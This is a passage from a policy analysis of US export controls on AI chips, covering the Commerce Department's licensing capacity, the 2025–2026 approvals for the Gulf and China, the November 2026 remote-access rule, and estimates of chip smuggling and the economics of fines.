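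The rule affected companies worldwide, but its docket lists only 67 public comments, so the comments add less than one might expect. The comment period ended two days after the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, so some companies may have decided not to comment.

### Which tasks the bureau could have done

The number of applications matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

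| Task | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting licensed chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, with automated records |
| Deciding applications | Probably | Only with more staff | No, without a major expansion |
| Approving data centers | Depends on the number of applicants | Depends on the number of applicants | Depends on the number of applicants |
| Verifying where chips are | Only at large, known sites | Only at large, known sites | Only at large, known sites |

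#### Counting licensed chips

A small team could have added up the TPP on 5,000 applications a year. For 15,000, the bureau would have wanted its licensing system to do the addition, which even old software can do easily.

The total would still have been a poor guide to the number of chips in a country. It would have included licensed chips that never shipped and missed many that arrived in the first few months. The bureau planned to count exports from January 2025, but for many quota countries exporters did not need a license until 15 May. The rule's transition terms also allowed shipments already on their way that day to arrive without one until 16 June. Companies had a strong incentive to send as many chips as possible before the May deadline.

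Officials could have looked for those shipments in US export filings, but the filings cover only goods that leave the United States. Manufacturers in Taiwan and elsewhere send many AI servers directly to customers in other countries. The bureau would have needed records from the manufacturers or foreign customs agencies to count those servers.

#### Deciding applications

Whether the bureau could have run the country quotas depends on the scenario. With 1,000 applications a year, it might have needed 6 to 17 more people, and it could have moved some staff from other work. Waiting times would still have been around two months, because that was the average before the rule.

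With 5,000 applications, the bureau would have needed between 29 and 86 more people, and the other departments would have needed similar reinforcements. Congress could have paid for the new staff, but they would not have been ready by May 2025. For at least the first year, the bureau would probably have made either chip exporters wait longer or everyone else wait while it dealt with chips.

With 15,000 applications, the system would probably have failed. Most would have been for small sales by resellers, so officials would have spent most of their time on a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. They could have approved small sales almost automatically, but then the license requirement would have added little protection.

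All of this assumes that the bureau's leaders let staff issue licenses. During the hold on new applications in early 2025, even the low scenario would have produced a backlog.

#### Approving data centers

The bureau created its approval program for data centers in October 2024, about three and a half months before the diffusion rule expanded it, so the bureau had no long record from which to estimate how much time an application took.

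BIS recognized that different companies might own the building, own the chips, run the digital security and use the computing power. Officials could therefore have had to review several companies within the 30-day limit for universal status. In ordinary licensing, the other departments alone have 30 days to give their recommendations.

If three reviewers each spent the full 30 days on every application, ten applications a year would take up about three people's time, and a hundred would take up about 27. Ten a year is realistic for universal status, because few companies outside China operate data centers on that scale. The large American cloud companies already meet the FedRAMP High security standard for some services they sell to the US government, although not necessarily at their data centers abroad.

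The bureau could probably have handled applications for universal status, though it might have decided some of them late. It is less likely to have managed applications for national status, because officials would have known less about many of the applicants. With no deadline, officials could have taken the time they needed, but companies would have had to use ordinary licenses and the country quota while they waited.

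#### Verifying where the chips are

The bureau was closer to being able to visit the largest sites regularly than its small number of overseas officers suggests. Suppose companies had 300 large data centers in the quota countries and the bureau wanted to visit each one once a year. Officers averaged about 135 checks each in fiscal 2025, and at that pace the visits would take two or three officers. If a large data center took five times as long as an average check, the visits would take eleven officers, almost everyone the bureau had abroad at the time. With the posts Congress has funded since then, the bureau could have made these visits and still checked other goods.

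The bureau could have visited only the sites it knew about and could get access to. Moving chips away from those sites could have been easy. The rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the favored group, but goods move between all of them without customs declarations. A company could have driven servers from Germany to Poland without the required license and left no customs record to alert the bureau. Officials would have had to notice that the servers were missing in Germany or find them in Poland.

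Small orders would have been out of reach for anything more than spot checks, and visits would have revealed even less about remote use.

These gaps are the same in all three scenarios because sales under an exception do not produce license applications. The low scenario may have required the most checking abroad. The bureau would have received few applications only if most chips moved under exceptions and advance approvals, and officials would then have had to find most violations after the chips shipped.

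## How has the bureau coped with the narrower chip licensing that followed?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security required AI chip licenses for far fewer countries than the diffusion rule would have covered. It approved some very large orders, including nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies. But the largest cases took months, and exporters spent a year unsure whether one of the main license requirements still applied. It is hard to tell how much of this came from a shortage of staff, because the White House's deals with Gulf governments and its dealings with China also affected when licenses were issued.

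The older controls covered China and the other arms-embargoed countries, some other countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Chinese-owned companies anywhere. A Malaysian or Brazilian company could generally buy chips without a license. Even with this narrower scope, the bureau took an average of 62 days per application in 2025. That average covers every kind of controlled good, so the few large chip cases are better evidence of how the bureau handled chip licensing.

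### Approvals for the Gulf

President Trump announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE while visiting the region in May 2025, the same week that the Commerce Department shelved the diffusion rule. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About six months later, on 19 November, Commerce authorized G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft had received licenses for its own data centers in the UAE that September.

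A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each of the November approvals was larger than a country's entire default quota under the diffusion rule. In those two decisions, officials approved more computing power than they might have licensed to a typical quota country in six years.

Commerce did not say when the companies had applied, so the six months cannot be read as a processing time. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first licenses under the UAE agreement came after the Emiratis had made plans to invest matching sums in the United States. If officials were waiting for those plans, more licensing staff would not have sped up the approvals. The Gulf cases are better evidence that the bureau can clear a very large order once the President wants it cleared, and a company in Portugal or Chile would not have had a presidential visit to support its application.

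The bureau also has to make sure the two companies keep to their conditions. It already had an export control officer in Dubai, which makes visits to G42 fairly easy. Its 2025 list of overseas posts included none in Saudi Arabia.

### Case-by-case licenses for China

The change for China was bigger. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is about the same. Until then, officials' default had been to deny applications to send such chips to China.

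The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. Officials began deciding case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presumed denial if the chips came from a third country, or if a Chinese company wanted them for a data center outside China.

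To qualify, an applicant had to arrange for other parties to do much of the checking:

- An independent American laboratory tests the chips in the United States before each shipment leaves. It can test a sample that it chooses itself, and it may have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.
- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. It also has to show that the computing power sent to China and Macau in that product is no more than half of what American customers have received.
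- The Chinese buyer describes its physical security and how it screens its own customers. Through the exporter, it also names any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Laboratory testing saves the bureau's engineers some work, though a chip's specifications are among the easiest things to verify, and the laboratory never sees the chips after they leave. The exporter also chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a reason to be lenient. But the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, so a careless one would risk losing this business.

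The buyer's promises matter more and are harder to check. An official in Washington cannot easily find out whether a Chinese cloud company has rented its H200s to a supplier of the Chinese military. The bureau promised to "routinely confirm" the certifications by any method it thought appropriate, but it had few inspectors in China.

The January rule is one of the few for which the bureau published an estimate of extra applications. The bureau expected 100 more a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of approval. At the fiscal 2023 workload per position, handling them would take less than one person's time. Even if each application took ten times the average effort, the bureau would need only about six people.

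The estimate of companies' time is less convincing. The bureau put the added burden at 28.3 hours a year, although 100 applications at its own figure of 29.7 minutes each would take almost 50 hours. Half an hour also seems very little time for an application with nine sets of certifications and supporting data.

### What the House records show

On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the China license records public. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr reports the exact figure as 879,868, covering H200s and MI325Xs from December 2025 through May 2026.

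The approvals came from 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an article by the site's automated reporter. If that number is right, the approvals averaged about 42,000 chips each. Together they covered at least as much computing power as seventeen default country quotas under the diffusion rule. The bureau decides more than 21 applications of all kinds in a typical morning, so it had enough people to process these, but that doesn't show whether they examined them well enough.

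Review and licensing took months. Nvidia told CNBC they had taken more than half a year, but the records show a shorter period, from December 2025 to 11 May 2026, the date of the bureau's summary of the approvals. Nvidia may have been counting discussions before it applied or steps after the approvals. One of its applications, for 445,000 H200s for Tencent, was dated 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before the rule that allowed case-by-case review.

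#### How closely officials looked

Critics of the approvals object to some of the buyers. The bureau authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. However, the Defense Department added some of the approved buyers only after the bureau had cleared their licenses, so officials could not have relied on the list in those cases.

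The committee also said that Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had found that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Neither company replied to CNBC's questions. It is unclear whether the bureau approved any sales involving them, and Mast raised this only as a possibility.

An official who visited before the bureau granted a license should have noticed an empty office, but the bureau makes few such checks. Officials would not have learned of the risk from the applications, since Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every one they submitted. Applicants have an obvious reason to choose that rating.

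The bureau's defenders reply that it turned down far more than it approved. Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst, told CNBC that officials seemed to have approved about one chip in four and were not approving everything "willy nilly". Tencent's total supports this a little, because it was only a third of what Nvidia requested for Tencent in that one December application.

But the share approved is a poor measure of scrutiny. Companies could have asked for more than they expected to get, and officials may have refused many chips simply by applying the January rule, which limited exports to half of American sales. Under that limit, Nvidia and AMD would need to sell at least 1.76 million of these chips to American customers before they could ship everything the bureau approved, and about 6.9 million before they could ship the full 3.4 million requested.

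#### Approved, but mostly not shipped

As of 11 May 2026, the records listed the approved shipments as "approved, not shipped". Two months later, Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Nvidia evidently shipped some more chips to China later. It said in November that H200 and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion from China in a quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

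The bureau was probably not the main obstacle to shipments. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. Beijing's decision also spared the bureau most of the hardest work, which would have been checking whether all 879,868 chips stayed with the approved buyers. The episode therefore provides some evidence of how the bureau decides large applications, but almost none of how it would supervise the chips afterwards.

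### Chinese-owned companies outside China

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the diffusion rule moved the 2023 license requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries to a different section of the export regulations. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, exporters asked whether that requirement had been suspended too.

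The bureau said on 31 May 2026 that the license requirement still applied. The requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to keep applying for licenses for sales covered by the requirement unless an exception was available.

The bureau says there was never a gap in the requirement. The regulations support this, because the requirement remained in force in its new section and GAO had found that Commerce had not legally repealed the diffusion rule. But exporters also have to understand a requirement for it to work, and Morrison Foerster wrote that there had been a "lack of clarity" since May 2025 about which parts of the rule that repeated earlier policy still mattered. A seller that took the announcement at face value could have shipped chips to a Chinese subsidiary without applying for a license,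 and officials would have had no application to alert them.

For more than a year, some sellers may have misread the announcement and failed to follow licensing rules that were still in force. How many did so is unknown. The guidance needed only a few paragraphs and a legal judgment, so a lack of licensing officers does little to explain the delay. Experienced regulatory staff would have been more useful, and turnover among Export Administration's senior staff had been high. Leaders might also have preferred to leave the question open while they worked on a replacement for the diffusion rule.

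### Staff shortages and political choices

There is evidence that both understaffing and politics have been problems for the bureau. Exporters of products with little political importance reported long waits, which suggests that the bureau had too few staff to process even ordinary applications quickly. The Gulf licenses followed agreements between governments and the China licenses followed a presidential announcement, which suggests that politics affected when licenses were issued.

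The administration also cut the bureau's workload for diplomatic reasons. In 2025 the bureau extended its blacklist restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted companies, which would have required licenses for sales to many more foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China. As a result, the bureau's ability to handle a full year of the additional applications was never tested.

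The department faced the opposite pressure in November 2026. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, reported that it was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle the chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and US intelligence agencies. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after press reports alleging a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The news drew attention to unpunished smuggling of Nvidia chips and increased pressure on the administration to act, according to an Al Jazeera report cited by Inquisitr.

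The department was then finalizing a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. When the rule came out on 16 November, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the Huang scandal.

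BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The bureau may have lacked the people to write the rule, or the White House may not have trusted the bureau's leaders to do so. Either way, the bureau's staff will have to answer questions about the rule and decide the license applications.

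### The November 2026 rule

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the diffusion rule. Its two main licensing provisions concern where chips go and who uses them remotely.

#### Five more countries

Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the requirement also applies to sales within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says all five present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

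The licensing requirement excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep buying chips for its data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This should keep many of the largest orders out of the licensing queue. Officials will still have to read the sellers' reports and check that buyers claiming an American parent have one.

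#### Data centers with Chinese customers

The second provision applies worldwide. A company needs a license to supply chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, and less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a single buyer purchase each year without a license.

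Before this rule, the bureau had treated computing services as largely outside its authority. It concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing power was not subject to the export regulations, and said so again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

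The 12 million TPP limit can apply to several sites combined. Suppose a Singaporean company rents a Chinese AI developer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand. Neither site reaches the limit, but together they exceed it. Morrison Foerster explains that the total counts if the sites are "linked", meaning the company networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. To establish that, an official would need to understand how the company had set up its network, because counting servers would not be enough.

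The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center bought its chips to serve Thai hospitals and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it then needs a license. Nothing crosses a border, so the bureau has no shipping papers to search. Officials would have to rely on the company to come forward, or learn about the new customer some other way.

Officials will decide these applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. They are stricter about purchases. A Chinese company trying to buy the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. A presumption for the case-by-case applications would have saved officials time, because they would not have had to weigh each one from scratch.

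There is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day. Officials would need some idea of what a company's customers were running to know whether it was keeping to the exemption.

### The work it adds

The bureau's summary of the rule and its press announcement give no estimate of how many applications to expect. The provisions suggest where the work will come from:

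| Provision | What companies have to send | What officials have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for five countries | Applications for buyers without an American parent | Who owns the buyer and whether it might resell the chips |
| Exclusion for American companies | Reports from the sellers | Whether the buyer's parent is really American |
| Data centers serving Chinese firms | Applications for new chips, and for existing services | Who the customers are and which sites are linked |
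| Exemption for recommender systems | No license application | Whether customers are using the chips for something else |
| Monitoring of countries that tolerate evasion | Nothing | Which governments are failing to act, and what penalty to recommend |

Chip factories are a sixth source of work. The rule gives some foreign chip designers fewer ways to show that their products are not controlled data center chips, so more of their customers or manufacturers may have to apply for licenses.

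Small sales could add to the bureau's workload. The rule removed the diffusion rule's exception for small orders, so a university in Singapore that wants one AI server may need a license unless an older exception applies. If each of the five countries had 125 such sales a year, as in the earlier high scenario, the bureau would receive 625 applications and need about four more people, assuming average effort per application. Singapore and Malaysia are large markets for AI hardware, so the real number could be several times higher. Five times as many applications would take about 18 people. The bureau could manage that with new hires but would struggle to find 18 people among its remaining staff.

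The data center applications will probably be fewer and much harder to review. Each could involve the company that owns the chips, another that operates them, several Chinese customers and sites in more than one country. The bureau's engineers and its officers abroad would both have to help.

#### A 90-day deadline

Data centers already providing more than 12 million TPP to these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The bureau says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat would matter to a company that needs to buy newer chips. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments "contestable", so some companies may challenge them instead of applying.

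The deadline is tight for the bureau as well. Companies must have the license by then, and the bureau's legal limit for deciding an application is also 90 days. A company that applied on the first day could receive an answer on the last day without the bureau being late. If the decision took 62 days, the 2025 average, the company would need to apply by 17 December 2026. These cases are harder than average, and any pauses in the bureau's count of days would add to the wait.

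The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so officials will be reading objections to the 12 million TPP limit while deciding the first applications under it. If many providers apply, the bureau will have to hurry its reviews, let some companies carry on without a license, or cut off services it might later have approved.

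## What does thin enforcement do to a global compute regime?

An agency with too few officials has to choose which applications to study and which buyers to visit. This would apply to another government or an international body as much as to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Smuggling can become safer and honest buyers can wait longer even if the written rules stay the same.

### The chance of finding a diverter

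The numbers in this example are invented. An agency supervises 400 data centers, five of which secretly send chips to forbidden buyers. Inspectors visit 40 centers a year, chosen at random, and always notice when chips are missing.

It is easiest to start with the chance that they miss all five. They leave 360 of the 400 centers unvisited, so the first diverter escapes with a probability of 360/400. If it does, 359 of the other 399 centers are unvisited, and the second diverter escapes with a probability of 359/399. Continuing to the fifth gives:

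360/400 × 359/399 × 358/398 × 357/397 × 356/396 ≈ 0.59

The inspectors therefore have a 41% chance of reaching at least one diverter in a given year. In about four out of five of the years when they do, they would reach only one, and the other four diverters would carry on. The agency would need 147 visits a year to have a 90% chance of reaching at least one.

Good targeting can help as much as adding inspectors. If analysts list 100 risky centers, including four of the five diverters, and inspectors make all 40 visits there, their chance of reaching at least one diverter rises to 88%. If the list includes only one diverter, the chance is 40%, no better than without the list.

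False paperwork lowers all these figures. The table shows what happens if it fools inspectors on half of their visits to diverters.

| How inspectors choose 40 centers | Visits always reveal diversion | Visits reveal it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 400 | 41% | 23% |
| From a list of 100 with four diverters | 88% | 59% |
| From a list of 100 with one diverter | 40% | 20% |

Smugglers have got past at least one inspection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by a research group that studies AI trends, describes a $120 million order that a broker known as William arranged. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the site. Epoch still counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled, so the inspection evidently did not stop the deal.

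Kurland (2024), then second-ranking enforcement official at the bureau, told a Senate subcommittee that the overwhelming majority of the bureau's 2023 checks targeted evasion by Russia and Iran or diversion to China. This targeting is a sensible use of a small staff, but nobody can use the results to estimate how common diversion is among ordinary buyers. Random checks would give a better estimate but catch fewer smugglers.

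An agency can also get more from its inspectors by punishing refusals. In October 2022, after China had not allowed an American check for over two years, the bureau announced that it might restrict a company if its government did not allow a visit within 60 days, and might put the company on the Entity List after another 60. Kurland said officials completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year. The threat only works on companies that still want American goods.

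### When a fine is worth the risk

The maximum civil fine under the Export Control Reform Act is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. The dollar figure normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not in 2026 because the government shutdown prevented the publication of the price data needed for the calculation, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* (2026) still listed the same amount in August 2026.

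For AI chips, the maximum penalty is usually twice the transaction's value. This exceeds the fixed maximum once a transaction is worth more than about $187,000, which is less than the price of eight H100s at $25,000 each.

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $10 million and resells them for $15 million, a profit margin of 50% on the purchase price. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction, or $20 million if that value is the purchase price. If the smuggler has a 10% chance of paying it, the expected fine is $2 million and the deal still earns $3 million on average. The smuggler breaks even only when the chance is 25%. Under this maximum fine, the break-even chance is always half the profit margin.

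This assumes the smuggler keeps the profit and pays the fine later. If officials seize the chips before the resale, the smuggler also loses the $10 million purchase price and makes no profit. The break-even chance then falls to about 14%, because a 14% risk of losing $30 million roughly cancels out an 86% chance of gaining $5 million.

The threat of prison lowers the break-even chance further. If the smuggler would pay $10 million to avoid the likely sentence, it falls to about 11%. But sentences don't grow in proportion to the deal, so for chips worth $1 billion, the same $10 million would hardly change the calculation. Prison may matter most to employees who help with a scheme for a small share of the profit, since each criminal violation can bring up to 20 years.

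Congress is considering a bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, that would raise the maximum civil fine to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. A House committee approved it 44 to 0 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but CSIS still described higher fines as pending legislation in September 2026.

| What the smuggler faces | Break-even chance at a 50% margin | Break-even chance at a 100% margin |
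|---|---|---|
| Fine of twice the value | 25% | 50% |
| Fine of twice the value and seizure | 14% | 25% |
| Fine of four times the value | 13% | 25% |
| Fine of four times the value and seizure | 9% | 17% |

The calculation uses the maximum fine, which the bureau rarely imposes. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252.5 million for illegal exports to China, exactly twice the exports' value. LexBlog, which publishes posts by lawyers, calls that uncommon and says most settlements are lower, often much lower. If smugglers expected a fine of half the value, a 50% margin would cover it even if they were certain to be caught.

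A smaller case shows how far settlements can fall below the maximum penalty. A California company committed 18 violations by selling about $400,000 of brushes to two blacklisted Chinese companies, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). The bureau could have fined it about $6.7 million but set the penalty at $1.7 million and suspended it, so the company may never have to pay.

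Front companies may avoid paying fines by closing before the fines arrive. The bureau can also bar a company from all dealings in American goods. That could cost an established manufacturer more than any fine, but a smuggler can get around the ban by registering a new front company. Civil penalties are therefore better at making large manufacturers careful than at deterring the people who run smuggling networks.

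Staffing matters because it affects the chance of punishment. David Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, told Congress that violators "exploit our limited numbers" by diverting more goods, and that current fines are too low to deter them (Peters (2026)). Peters was asking for more money and tougher penalties at the time, but his argument follows from arithmetic, since an agency that halves its chance of catching a smuggler has to double the fine to deter the same deal.

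### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and about thirteen times the default three-year quota for a country under the diffusion rule. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely.

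The estimate combines two methods. For the first, Epoch added up publicly alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. After allowing for buyers who bypass that market, it arrived at 700,000.

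Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. One is the alleged scheme to divert Super Micro's servers, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Neither set of allegations has been proved in court.

The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that journalists and authorities have discovered about 25% of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is an educated guess. A smuggler's chance of being fined is presumably lower than the chance of being discovered, because a newspaper can expose a smuggler whom no government punishes.

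Other estimates are somewhat lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. The table uses Epoch's conversion of all three estimates into H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total for both years |
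|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's second method draws on the CNAS model. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Smuggling has continued since then. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) and concluded that China was still obtaining restricted chips. A longer C4ADS analysis, published in September 2026, traced purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

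#### The case for partial enforcement

Even weak enforcement can raise smugglers' costs. They have to pay for front companies, brokers and false papers, and someone has to risk arrest. If nobody enforced the ban, competition among sellers would push the price of smuggled chips down toward the legal price. Epoch says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company with $250 million could buy only 5,000 to 6,700 H100s instead of 10,000.

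But the evidence on prices is mixed. One broker in Epoch's list sold chips worth $180 million for $230 million, only about 1.3 times the original price. According to the headline of a September 2024 Financial Times article cited by CNAS, Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. A high purchase price evidently did not always mean a high price for the companies using the chips.

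The mark-up on smuggled chips makes them expensive for Chinese buyers, but it also funds the smuggling. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double the $55 million it gives for the bureau's annual enforcement budget. Peters puts the enforcement budget for fiscal 2025 at $87 million, in which case the profits would be about 1.6 times the budget.

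Partial enforcement has probably reduced computing power in China, since buyers paid more per chip and some must have gone without. This helps if the aim is to slow China down, but it is far from enough for a regime that depends on keeping each country below a numerical limit.

### Delay as an unwritten quota

A licensing office that cannot keep up with applications limits exports, even if the written quota is generous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country's quota is 500,000 chips a year. Companies file 250 applications for 1,600 chips each and 1,000 for 100 chips each, which together equal the quota. Officials can decide only 1,000 of the 1,250 applications.

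If they take the large orders first, they can approve all 250 of them and 750 of the small ones. They will have licensed 475,000 chips, or 95% of the quota, and the system will look as if it is working well, even though the 250 companies still waiting are all small buyers.

Officials would have good reasons to process the largest applications first, since one large decision releases as many chips as sixteen small ones and the largest companies complain the loudest. Deciding applications in order of arrival would be fairer but would still favor large companies. Unlike a university buying its first server, they can spread legal costs over thousands of chips, apply long before they need the hardware and use their existing data centers while they wait.

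Buyers in poor countries are likely to wait longer, because officials may find fewer reliable company records there and have no staff nearby to visit the buyer. The wait may also cost these buyers more if they borrow at higher interest rates. During a six-month delay, a company that has borrowed $10 million for a building and its power supply pays $250,000 in interest at 5% a year, but $750,000 at 15%.

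Governments can see the limit in a published quota and argue for a higher one. A backlog can leave small companies and poor countries with fewer chips without any official having to decide that they should get fewer. Companies that give up also drop out of the statistics on waiting times.

A backlog mostly slows the buyers who apply for licenses, though some supporters of limits on AI might welcome anything that slows the spread of chips. Some of these buyers might pay extra for chips without a license, which would raise smugglers' profits. If a smuggler's margin rose from 50% to 100%, the chance of a maximum fine would have to double from 25% to 50% to deter the deal.

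### Who gets a decision

When officials cannot study every case, someone has to decide which to study first. A company that can reach a minister may get its application moved up, and the others then wait longer. This can happen without corruption, because a busy official may sensibly assume that an application with a senior colleague's support is important, or that a deal between governments cannot wait.

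The effect is strongest where the rules leave the outcome open. Under case-by-case review, for example, a senior official can change the result without breaking a rule. Senior Commerce Department officials have reportedly taken a close interest in individual licenses. An international agency would probably face similar pressure from its largest funders.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also given itself wide discretion over countries. Under its November 2026 rule, a government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The rule's summary does not specify how much evasion would lead to each penalty. That flexibility could help the bureau persuade a reluctant government to cooperate, but a small country might reasonably suspect that the bureau would treat a larger trading partner more gently for the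 same conduct.

Thin enforcement also leaves more decisions to companies. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bureau required neither specific components in semiconductor companies' compliance programs nor meaningful outside review of them. Each company could therefore largely decide how hard to question a suspicious buyer, even though it would earn money from the sale. The Super Micro charges suggest how badly this can go wrong, as FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) points out.

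### Totals that look more accurate than they are

A quota based on licenses counts the chips that officials have approved. Suppose a country has a quota of 50,000 H100s and officials have licensed 40,000, of which smugglers then move 15,000 to China. The country's published total is still 40,000, although only 25,000 chips are left there, and China's total is 15,000 too low. If honest companies then apply for another 15,000, officials will have to refuse 5,000 of them for exceeding the quota.

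Megaspeed may be a real example on a larger scale. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. There could be an innocent explanation, and Epoch allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China. If all of them did, they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice a default country quota.

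Officials may also take a lack of detected violations as a sign that the system is working. In the earlier example of 400 data centers, an official might think it equally likely that five are diverting chips and that none are. If inspectors make 40 random visits and find nothing, the official's estimate of the chance that five are diverting should fall only from 50% to 37%, because inspectors would miss all five 59% of the time. If paperwork fools inspectors half the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

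A government that counted only legal imports and domestic production would miss about a third of China's computing power on Epoch's central estimate, and more than half at the top of Epoch's range. It might then overestimate its own lead, or agree to an international limit that China had already exceeded.

### A comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience checking that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The agency reports that it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025 (IAEA 2025), and that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

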